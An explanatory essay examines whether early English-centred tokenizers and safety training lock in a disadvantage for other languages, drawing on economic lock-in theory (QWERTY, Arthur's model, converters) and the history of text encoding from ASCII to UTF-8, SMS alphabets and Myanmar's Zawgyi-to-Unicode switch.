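# Do early English-centred tokenizers and safety training lock in a disadvantage for other languages?

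## What tokenizers and safety training are, and why English came first

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by choosing continuations one small piece at a time. A tokenizer cuts text into these pieces, called tokens, before the model processes it. Safety training comes near the end of a model's development and teaches it to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. American developers built the early versions of both mostly from English material, and people now use the resulting models in many other languages. It is unclear whether those early choices left speakers of these languages with a lasting disadvantage or with a gap that ordinary progress will close.

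### From text to numbers

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the industry standard for characters, gives every character a number. UTF-8, the usual way of storing those numbers, writes each one as one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation marks belong to an older American standard, ASCII, and take one byte each. Every other character takes two to four bytes; "ç", for example, takes two.

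A model could work on bytes directly, with a vocabulary of only 256 items. The usual objection is that the resulting sequences are too long, as Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. Nearly all current models are transformers, which relate every position in a text to every other, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the computation this takes. Developers therefore want longer units, and most use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to get them.

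*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The developer takes a large sample of text and splits it into words, then into bytes. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, updates the sample and counts again. If "th" and "e" are the most common pair at some step, "the" enters the vocabulary. This repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. The tokenizer then applies the merges in the same order to any new text. Because the program merges whatever is common in the sample and leaves the rest in fragments, a mostly English sample yields mostly English tokens.

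Each token has an integer as its label. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023, the sentence "Have a great day!" becomes 12389, 264, 2294, 1938 and 0. The model has a table with one row of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token in the vocabulary, and it computes with these rows, not the labels. It then produces a score for every token, and the next token is chosen using these scores.

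The vocabulary has to exist before the main training run starts, because it determines which rows of that table training will adjust, along with the rest of the model, and which candidates the model will score. Changing the vocabulary afterwards is awkward because row 2294, for example, holds what the model learned about "great", and a new vocabulary might give that number to a piece of a Bengali word.

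### The stages of training

Pretraining, the main training run, starts with a model made of random numbers and adjusts them over trillions of tokens so that the model predicts the next token better. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet fit for practical use. Many developers now add mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, mixed with general text. Post-training follows, often on orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Each stage starts with the model produced by the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a recent family of open models, describes this sequence, ending with a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations and a safety check.

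Safety training is mostly a part of post-training, and its basic recipe is public. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, that is, good answers to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts of this kind. Then came preference ratings. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, training reduces the quantity

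−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer has much the higher score. In the last step the language model answered further prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained on demonstrations. Nothing in the formula mentions a language. But the reward model's only evidence is the comparisons that people made, and those people were comparing English answers.

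During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the finished model would usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues left refusal training to later work and proposed adversarial testing, in which people look for a model's worst behaviour and add what they find to the training data. Refusal training and adversarial testing are now ordinary practice. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the main techniques as human feedback, fine-tuning on safety examples, adversarial "red teaming" and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles.

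Safety training takes little computing compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, the demonstration and reinforcement stages together took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. If safety training is hard to repeat in another language, processing power is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Why English came first

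The English bias of OpenAI's early models began as a deliberate choice. For GPT-2, in 2019, the company filtered a multilingual collection of documents to keep only the English ones. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, attribute this to concerns that other languages would use up the small model's capacity. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the sample used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was also 99% English. They inferred this from the order of the tokenizer's merges. Each merge must have joined the most frequent pair in the sample at that step, which limits what the mixture of languages can have been. A program can then search for the proportions that best fit thousands of these limits.

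GPT-3 had more than a hundred times GPT-2's capacity, and OpenAI no longer excluded other languages, but 93% of the words in its training text were English. The company also kept GPT-2's tokenizer. Brown and colleagues named this as a possible reason that GPT-3 scored more than ten points below earlier systems on BLEU, a standard translation score, when translating into Romanian. InstructGPT used the same tokenizer. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of its prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. So a vocabulary built for a small English model was still in use two models later, after the original reason for leaving other languages out had largely gone.

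The supply of text also favoured English. Most early models drew heavily on the web, especially Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Common Crawl says its data was used to train at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, and acknowledges an "overrepresentation of English-language content". According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English was the language of 49.5% of websites with a known language on 15 August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. The English share was 49.2% a year earlier, so there is no sign of it falling.

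English accounts for half of all websites but 93% of the training set. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts sites in 2026 and the other counts words in text that came mostly from crawls between 2016 and 2019. But selection probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI chose crawled pages by how closely they resembled reference texts it considered high quality, then added curated collections, including the English-language Wikipedia.

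The laboratory's location and the people it could hire mattered more for safety training. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, took most of InstructGPT's prompts from its own customers, most of whom came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. It hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, so the team very likely included native speakers of Tagalog and Bengali. A lack of people who knew other languages therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The contractors worked on English prompts because those were what customers sent.

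Developers have since changed the mix of languages, more visibly in tokenizers than in training text. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 39% of the sample used to train the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, was non-English, with 68 languages making up at least 0.1% each. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and added 27,744 of its own, from a sample that was 48% non-English. Yet only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were multilingual, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), hardly more than GPT-3's 7%.

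Although those shares are similar, the amounts of text differ greatly. Eight per cent of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is 1.2 trillion, whereas 7% of the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training run is about 21 billion (a rough figure, because the 7% refers to words). A language's share of the training data can therefore stay small while the amount of text in that language grows more than fiftyfold. It is hard to establish how far this holds for the strongest current models, because their developers seldom publish the make-up of their training data.

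### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is plenty of digital text and labelled data in it, and low-resource if there is little, regardless of how many people speak it. Bengali, for example, has well over 200 million speakers but accounts for 0.1% of the websites in the W3Techs count, while Danish has around six million speakers and accounts for 0.4%.

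Counting websites is a crude way to measure this. Chinese has only 1.3% in the same table, and nobody would call it low-resource. There is no agreed threshold for that term, and some researchers would put Bengali in a middle group. A language may also have a fair amount of ordinary text but almost none of the labelled data that safety training needs, which consists of harmful requests with suitable answers. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most safety methods assume large annotated datasets of a kind that most of the world's languages do not have. They also cite a case in Hausa, a major West African language, in which a model described toxic local products as safe.

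### The lock-in claim

Lock-in means, roughly, that an early choice persists because leaving it costs more than those able to change it would gain. Applied to language models, the claim has four premises:

1. Speakers of other languages are at a disadvantage, in what they pay, in how well models work for them or in how safely models respond.
2. Early design choices, namely English-centred tokenizers and English safety data, caused that disadvantage.
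3. The disadvantage reinforces itself.
4. Reversing it costs more than those able to reverse it will pay.

The claim holds only if the disadvantage is real, comes from tokenizers or safety training, and is hard to remove. If it were easy to remove, it would only be a delay, and if it came from somewhere else, changing tokenizers or safety data would not remove it.

Scarcity of text is the obvious alternative to early design as a cause of the disadvantage. Even with the fairest possible tokenizer, a model would have far less Bengali than English to learn from. The size of the disadvantage is also uncertain, because training in one language has some effect in others. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data, although it often replied in English. Ouyang and colleagues gave only examples of this and no measurements.

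The history of InstructGPT suggests how the disadvantage could reinforce itself. Its prompts came from people who already used OpenAI's models, and these users had reason to write in the language that worked best. If a model serves Bengali speakers badly, fewer of them use it, fewer Bengali prompts reach its developer, and the next model has less Bengali to train on. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, and a developer can break the loop by buying or commissioning the missing data.

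Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default, and that training a model from scratch is often out of reach for communities whose languages have few resources. So the people who are disadvantaged mostly cannot remove the disadvantage themselves. Tokenizers and safety training are also hard to change for different reasons. Giving a tokenizer a new vocabulary disturbs what the model learned in pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most computing. More safety training takes little computing, but it needs examples and judgements in each language, and for most languages somebody would first have to produce them.

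## What would count as lock-in

Changing a tokenizer or extending safety training to another language takes money and effort, as almost any change does, but that alone does not make an early choice permanent. Economists have argued since the 1980s about when the cost of switching does lock in an early choice, first over the typewriter keyboard and later over video recorders. Most of the distinctions they drew also apply to language models.

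### The keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still begin with the letters QWERTY. Christopher Sholes arrived at nearly that order around 1870 by trial and error, because his typewriter's typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and rivals soon appeared with other layouts and mechanisms that did not jam. One layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

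David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's layout. A keyboard and a typist's training were useful only if they matched. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines a little more useful to everyone. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David calls these three conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversible investment.

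He calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence where it ends. One of his illustrations is an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The early draws largely settle the final proportions, but these can take any value, and both colours survive. If being ahead gives a colour a large enough advantage in later draws, one colour's share instead approaches 100%. Both games are path-dependent, but lock-in occurs only where one colour crowds out the other.

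### Arthur's model with numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose work David drew on, gave lock-in its best-known mathematical form. The model appears in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B, which nobody owns. Each person takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

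Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, that the others have the reverse values, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 8 + 0.1n_A from A and 10 + 0.1n_B from B. That person chooses A when

0.1(n_A − n_B) > 2, that is, when A leads by more than 20.

| A's lead | A's advantage for someone who prefers B | A's advantage for someone who prefers A |
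|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

Once A leads by 21, every later arrival chooses A whatever their taste, because each choice widens the lead. The same happens with B if it gets 21 ahead. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses, and it always reaches one of the two limits eventually. From a tie, each technology has an even chance of winning. One of them gets 21 ahead after 441 arrivals on average, if people who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can therefore predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one.

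The table also shows why the timing of help for the trailing technology matters. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 8. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones may swing the whole market and drive out the other technology.

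Lock-in in Arthur's model depends on increasing returns. If every adoption made a technology less attractive, as happens with hydroelectric power when a country uses up its best dam sites, the market would settle at an even split. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies may survive. Showing lock-in therefore requires finding both an early lead and the mechanism that makes it grow.

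Lock-in in this example also does no harm overall. If B had won, half the people would still have ended up with their favourite. Lock-in does harm when the excluded technology had more potential. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B would be better once more than thirty people used it. Each person in turn picks A, so B never reaches that many users.

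Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than any of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it. His examples are the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. OpenAI's reuse of GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 fits this description.

### The objection, and three degrees of path dependence

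David wrote that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence came partly from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. Retraining a group of typists on it reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of only about 2% to 6%, far below the 20–40% in the Apple advertisement that David had quoted. If the alternative is hardly better, keeping QWERTY was not a mistake.

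Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis), made the objection general by dividing path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who once parted their hair on the left, and has done so ever since, has lost nothing.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it and find it costly to change, but they did as well as they could with what they knew.
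- Third-degree: a better outcome is, or once was, both known and feasible, and people did not take it.

Only the third degree is an error that somebody could remedy, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers use evidence for the other two to make it seem plausible. They don't count an alternative as feasible if its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to move together, exceed its benefits. They also reject comparisons with a history that never happened. For example, nobody can know whether electric cars would have overtaken petrol cars if engineers had worked on them since 1900, as some people argued, because nobody knows what that research would have found. A similar caution applies to claims about how good language models would be today if developers had built them for every language from the start.

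They expect remediable errors to be rare because a known improvement is an opportunity for profit. Arthur's technologies have no owners, but most real ones do, and an owner of B could subsidise the first thirty users and recover the money from later ones. Their main historical case is home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Machines using JVC's rival VHS format, which could record for longer, went on sale there in the summer of 1977. They were outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Sony lost its early lead even though people who swapped or rented tapes had good reason to own the same format as everyone else.

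According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes on History, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory market experiments in 2009 to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. This is also evidence against the idea that markets easily get stuck with inferior products, but it is weaker evidence about systems that people have spent decades learning and building on.

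### Replies, and the question of who gains

David answered that disputing the history of one keyboard does not refute the theory. This seems right, though it leaves the theory without its best-known example. Farrell and Saloner (1985) had also shown, in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, that the trap is possible. They proved that firms with identical preferences and complete information will not stay stuck on an inferior standard. With incomplete information they can, because each may be willing to move only if the others do, without knowing whether they would. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such coordination problems can arise, but dispute how often they last.

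A different weakness matters more for languages. Liebowitz and Margolis judge outcomes by whether the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. They also assume that people who would benefit from a better path will pay for it. An article carried by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, applies similar reasoning to typing. It argues that if retraining isn't worthwhile for someone who knows QWERTY, then QWERTY is efficient. But the choice of layout also affects children who haven't learned one yet. They wouldn't need retraining, but they have no say in which keyboards their schools buy.

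It helps to separate three quantities. Let C be the cost of switching, g the gain to those able to make the switch, and G the gain to everyone, including them. The harmful kind of lock-in is then

g < C < G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a repair for one language would cost a developer $5 million, bring it $2 million in extra revenue and be worth another $18 million to speakers of the language. The developer would lose $3 million, so it will not make the repair on its own, although the total gain is four times the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the speakers do not cover the $3 million. Perhaps they are poor, or there are millions of them and no organisation acts for them all. If organising them would cost more than the repair's net benefit of $15 million, Liebowitz and Margolis would not count the disadvantage as a remediable error. The disadvantage would still exist,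 and a government or foundation might remove it by paying for the repair without having to organise the speakers.

### Converters

A converter lets rival systems work together without replacing either. In 1988, the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn studied such devices, which they called gateway technologies, in the history of electricity supply. One example is the rotary converter, which let equipment built for direct current draw on an alternating-current supply. According to Choi's summary of their finding in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (1993), the discovery of a converter can tip the balance between competing standards. Punycode, which writes domain names from other scripts in ASCII characters, is also a converter.

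Sometimes a converter removes the obstacle altogether. David mentions that the Apple IIc, a 1980s computer, had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, so a typist could change layouts without anyone else having to. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, therefore considers QWERTY technically inefficient only between Dvorak's invention and the arrival of the personal computer. Most people still kept using QWERTY, which suggests that the gain was too small to justify relearning, as Liebowitz and Margolis had argued.

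A converter can also make a disadvantage tolerable enough to last. Suppose a better system would be worth 10 more to its users than the present one and switching would cost 5, for a net gain of 5. A converter costs 2 and provides 6 of the 10, for a net gain of 4. Switching is the better option, but everyone has to switch at once, whereas people can install a converter on their own. Once they have, switching would add only the remaining 4 and still cost 5, so nobody has a reason to switch and the disadvantage of 4 becomes permanent. Seifert and Vare (2009), in *Adoption of network technologies in the presence of converters*, find that introducing a converter may speed up lock-in, prolong it or reverse it.

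It also matters who pays for a converter. In Choi's model, newcomers adopt a superior technology that is incompatible with the one existing users own. A converter bought by either group helps both, so each would like the other to buy. Suppose a converter costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, and each newcomer it connects to is worth 0.01 a year to an existing user. Waiting saves that user 5 a year in interest, so the user buys only after 500 newcomers have arrived. That is twice as long as the best wait for both groups together, which ends at 250 newcomers because the converters are worth as much to the newcomers as to the people buying them.

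If the existing group is large enough, newcomers buy converters as they arrive rather than wait for existing users to buy them. They continue to do so even after they outnumber the existing users, who never need converters. This arrangement is efficient in Choi's basic model, even though newcomers bear its whole cost. Farrell and Saloner (1992) also show, in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, that a firm that is the only supplier of one of the technologies may have an incentive to keep conversion costly.

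### What resembles lock-in

Scarcity of data can look like lock-in because it also produces a persistent gap. We can tell them apart by imagining a developer who starts from nothing today, with no old vocabulary or safety data to protect. If that developer would do equally badly in Bengali because there is too little Bengali text, early design is not holding Bengali back. G in the inequality is then small, because replacing the old design would bring little benefit. The distinction is less clear if speakers write less in their own language because models handle it badly, since the design then causes part of the scarcity.

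In a delay, g already exceeds C, so whoever can make the repair has a reason to, but has not finished it. OpenAI's move to a more multilingual tokenizer for GPT-4o looks more like delay than lock-in, since nobody had to force the company to make it. A delay can still do a lot of damage, as Choi's late converters suggest. But speeding up a repair that is coming anyway is much easier than paying for one that nobody would otherwise make.

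Some disadvantages result from trade-offs that are still worth making, and these are not lock-in. A vocabulary has a limited number of entries, so every piece of a Bengali word in it takes the place of something else. The trade-off is reasonable if a developer starting afresh, with today's knowledge and giving weight to all users, would divide the entries in the same way. OpenAI's English-only filter for GPT-2 may have been a reasonable trade-off at the time. A trade-off can become lock-in if the reason for it disappears and the design stays. A choice that is good for the developer but bad for users as a whole does not count as a trade-off here, even if it was deliberate.

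### Four tests

Four tests follow from this, for tokenizers and safety training alike.

1. Is there a feasible alternative? Somebody must have built a system that serves the language better, or be able to build one with known methods, at a cost below its total benefit. A working example is much stronger evidence than a guess about how things might have gone.
2. Does the disadvantage reinforce itself? In Arthur's example each new adopter of A makes B harder to revive. With language models the loop might run through users, training text or shared software. If no such loop exists, the cost of leaving stays roughly where it is, and falling prices or better methods may eventually overcome it.
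3. How does the switching cost compare with the private gain? This means identifying who is able to make the change, what they would have to spend or give up, and how much of the benefit would come back to them.
4. What remains after repair? A converter or a retrofit may close most of a gap and leave too little to justify replacing the system underneath. The measure of lasting disadvantage is therefore the gap that is left once the repairs people have reason to make are in place.

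## How text encoding outgrew ASCII and what it kept

Text encoding, the storing of characters as bytes, is a good first case for these tests because the original choice was about as English-centred as it could be, and engineers have had more than sixty years to undo it. ASCII had no codes for most of the world's writing. Nearly every script now has codes, but their lengths are still unequal, and English letters have the shortest ones.

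### From ASCII to UTF-8

The American Standard Code for Information Interchange (ASCII) appeared in 1963. It uses 7 bits, so it has 2⁷ = 128 codes, of which 95 stand for printable characters (Project Gutenberg News, 2011). The other 33 are control codes, such as the instruction to start a new line.

Swedish has 29 letters, three more than ASCII includes. The Nordic countries made room for their extra letters by giving some of the codes a second meaning. According to a guide hosted by Lysator, a Swedish student computer club, the Norwegian and Swedish versions of the code replaced symbols that programmers use all the time (the braces, square brackets, vertical bar and backslash) with national letters. Code that an American had typed as {x[1]} appeared on a Swedish screen as äxÄ1Åå.

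Eight-bit bytes left another 128 codes free above ASCII's, and different countries and companies filled them differently. Byte 228 is "ä" in the Western European table ISO-8859-1 and "д" in the Windows table for Cyrillic. Some national encodings were very compact. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) mentions one for Tamil and one for Georgian that needed one byte per character, and others for Chinese and Korean that needed two. But these encodings did not cover all other scripts, and a program had to know which one a file used to display it correctly.

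Unicode, first published in 1991, replaced this patchwork with a single numbered list of characters, whose first 128 entries match ASCII's. The list now has 159,866 characters, according to *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026). One byte can't represent that many, so Unicode also needs a rule for turning the numbers into bytes.

Giving every character the same number of bytes would have been the simplest rule, but it would have made English files two to four times as large and unreadable to existing programs. UTF-8, which Ken Thompson and Rob Pike designed in 1992, avoids both problems. Characters numbered below 128 keep their single byte, so every ASCII file is already a valid UTF-8 file. Every other character begins with a byte that indicates how many more bytes follow. Many older programs written only for ASCII could pass these longer sequences along without damaging them.

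This meant that switching took almost no work for people whose files were in English. An American company with little interest in Thai could adopt an encoding that included it without converting anything. UTF-8 became the most common encoding on the web in 2008 and passed 60% in 2012, according to Google data cited in Wikipedia's *Popularity of text encodings*. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of character encodings for websites* (2026) puts its share at 99.0% of websites with a known encoding as of 31 August 2026, with ISO-8859-1 second at 0.8%.

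### What compatibility cost

The price of compatibility is visible in the bytes. Each letter in this table stands for a "k" sound.

| Letter | Script | Unicode number | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Latin | 107 | 107 |
| к | Cyrillic | 1082 | 208, 186 |
| क | Devanagari (Hindi) | 2325 | 224, 164, 149 |
| ก | Thai | 3585 | 224, 184, 129 |
| က | Burmese | 4096 | 225, 128, 128 |

The number of bytes UTF-8 uses for a character depends on the character's position in the Unicode list. A two-byte sequence has 11 bits for the character's number, enough for 2,048 numbers, but the first 128 already have single bytes, which leaves room for 1,920 characters. Accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic come early enough to fit. The main scripts of India and Southeast Asia come later and need three bytes per character.

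Most of that space is redundant. Tamil occupies a block of 128 positions, and 7 bits would be enough to tell them apart, but UTF-8 uses 24 bits for each character. The first byte of every Tamil character is 224 and the second is always 174 or 175, so nearly all the information is in the third.

The length of a text in bytes depends on how many characters the language needs, as well as how many bytes each character takes. Van der Goot's example is the word "children", which takes eight bytes in English, five in Danish ("børn"), eight in Ukrainian ("діти") and nine in Chinese ("孩子们"). Chinese is almost level with English here even though each of its characters takes three bytes. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. All three scripts use three bytes per character, so the difference comes from the number of characters,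 not from UTF-8. UTF-8 makes Burmese text three times as long as it would be at one byte per letter, but even at that length it would be about a third longer than the Chinese text at three bytes per character.

Van der Goot measured how much space a different allocation of the short codes would save. He took the first 10,000 characters of web text in each of 1,742 combinations of language and script and sorted all the characters by frequency. The most frequent ones got one byte, the next group two and the rest three. He used a program to try different ways of dividing the 256 byte values. The best reserved 16 values to begin two-byte codes and 3 to begin three-byte codes, which left 237 for single-byte characters and made room for 16 × 256 = 4,096 two-byte ones. This shrank the sample by 10.7%, from 34,126,685 bytes to 30,479,531.

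That is a modest gain for giving up compatibility with every existing text file. It is also an average, and sorting by frequency gives shorter codes to letters that are common across the whole sample. Many languages use the Latin alphabet, so Latin letters would keep many of the single-byte codes. Burmese letters would probably drop from three bytes to two.

His second proposal is designed for fairness instead. One byte would identify the script, and the bytes after it would identify characters within that script. Of the 175 scripts in Unicode, 150 are small enough to need only one further byte per character, 24 need two, and Chinese characters need three. If the script byte appeared only where the script changes, a long passage of Burmese would take little more than one byte per letter. Van der Goot did not measure the saving from this scheme or train a model with either proposal.

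### Seventy characters instead of 160

The extra bytes seldom matter on a website, where one photograph takes up more space than a long article and ordinary compression removes much of the repetition. They matter when space is fixed, as it is in a text message. A message holds 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits. Under 3GPP's *Individual parameters*, part of the mobile industry's standard TS 23.038, phones have to support a 7-bit alphabet similar to ASCII. Support for other character sets is optional, although 3GPP, the body that maintains the standard, acknowledges that the default alphabet serves many languages poorly. Most other scripts need a 16-bit set called UCS-2. The limits follow directly:

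- 1,120 ÷ 7 = 160 characters in the default alphabet
- 1,120 ÷ 16 = 70 characters in UCS-2

A phone normally uses one character set for a whole message, so a single letter from outside the default alphabet, such as the Turkish "ş", can lower the limit to 70 characters. Phones split longer texts into parts, each with a short header that lets the receiving phone put them back together. The header leaves room for 153 characters per part in the default alphabet and 67 in UCS-2. A 160-character text therefore takes three messages in Hindi but only one in English, and people who paid by the message paid three times as much to send it in Hindi.

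In 2008, 3GPP began to repair this with national language tables, starting with Turkish, according to the change history in 3GPP's *Example of locking shift*. A "single shift" table provides additional characters. The phone puts an escape code before each one, so it takes 14 bits, while the rest of the message stays at 7 bits per character. A "locking shift" table replaces the default alphabet for the whole message, so all its characters take 7 bits. The message then needs a four-byte header to identify the table, which leaves 136 bytes for text. That is enough for 155 characters, more than twice as many as UCS-2 allows.

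Later 3GPP editions of the standard include tables for Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In principle, this nearly closes the gap for those languages. There seem to be no published figures on how many phones and networks used the tables, but there is reason to doubt that many did, because a sender could not easily know whether the recipient's phone supported them. According to 3GPP's *Template for Locking Shift Language Tables*, a phone that does not understand the escape code shows a space in its place. UCS-2 was therefore safer for manufacturers, even though it cost senders more.

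Network operators also had little incentive to press for the change. An operator that charged by the message earned more from a Hindi text sent in three parts than from the same text sent in one, so it may even have lost money from the change. Internet messaging services such as WhatsApp, which have no 140-byte limit, later took over much of this traffic. This removed the disadvantage for many people without any fix to text messaging itself.

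### Myanmar's two encodings

In Myanmar the main obstacle to Unicode was Zawgyi, a local encoding developers had built because computers there could not yet display Burmese properly. Unicode had included the Burmese script since September 1999, according to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Myanmar*. Burmese marks attach to a consonant from several sides and change shape depending on what is next to them. Unicode gives each element of a syllable one code ("myo" has five elements) but relies on software to work out its shape, which Windows could not do at the time.

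*Battle of the fonts*, an article by Hotchkiss published before the switch to Unicode, describes how the developer Ngwe Tun got round this. His font, Myazedi, gave each shape of each mark its own code, and typists chose the right shape themselves, in one case from eight. A licence cost $100, or $1,000 for a business that published content. Zawgyi, released in 2006, worked the same way and was free.

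The Unicode font Myanmar3 followed in December 2007. Slides from MIMU (2016), an information service for aid organisations in Myanmar, list its release with the comment "too late!" Monks had led mass protests that September, and people had gone online for news. Hotchkiss reports that the main news portal used Zawgyi and linked to its download, and that a well-known blogger wrote instructions for blogging with it. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) recounts that when SIM card prices collapsed a few years later and millions of people bought their first phone, local shops installed Zawgyi for them. Some manufacturers preinstalled it.

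This is very close to Arthur's model. Each reader who installed Zawgyi gave writers another reason to use it, and everything written in it gave other readers a reason to install it. Windows and macOS fully supported Burmese in Unicode by 2011, but about 90% of people in Myanmar were still using Zawgyi in September 2019, according to an estimate in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*.

There were good reasons to switch from Zawgyi to Unicode. Zawgyi used codes that Unicode reserves for minority languages such as Shan, Mon and Karen, so nobody could write those languages with it. Hotchkiss counted six ways of encoding "myo" that all look right on the screen but that a computer treats as different words, so searches missed much of what they should have found. Burmese Wikipedia, which is in Unicode, was unreadable on most phones in the country. But anyone who switched alone could no longer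 read what their friends wrote. Phone makers that switched risked losing customers, and news sites risked losing readers.

Advocates of Unicode tried to persuade people to switch to it in 2015 and failed. A second set of slides from MIMU (2016) concludes that the change would have to come from the top, with a fixed date and rules for phone sellers and telecoms companies. The government did roughly this. Its own departments had switched by April 2019. From 1 October, telecoms companies, banks and the media also had to use Unicode by law, according to the Inquirer's *Code War* (2019), a report from Yangon a few days before the deadline. Celebrities publicised the date and volunteers updated people's phones in teashops. An estimated 10% to 15% of phones, mostly older ones, could not convert, so some of the cost of switching fell on people who could not afford a newer phone.

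Facebook, which for most people in Myanmar was the internet, supplied a converter. Building it was difficult because both encodings use the same range of numbers, from 4096 to 4255, and nothing in a text marks which one its writer used. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes a model, trained on posts whose encoding was already known, that estimated how likely a sequence of codes was in Zawgyi and in Unicode. The app also drew a test string on the phone and measured its width. Codes that combine into one character in one encoding stay separate in the other, so the width showed which encoding the phone was using. If the post's encoding differed from the phone's, Facebook's servers converted the post. Short comments were harder because they gave the model less text to work with.

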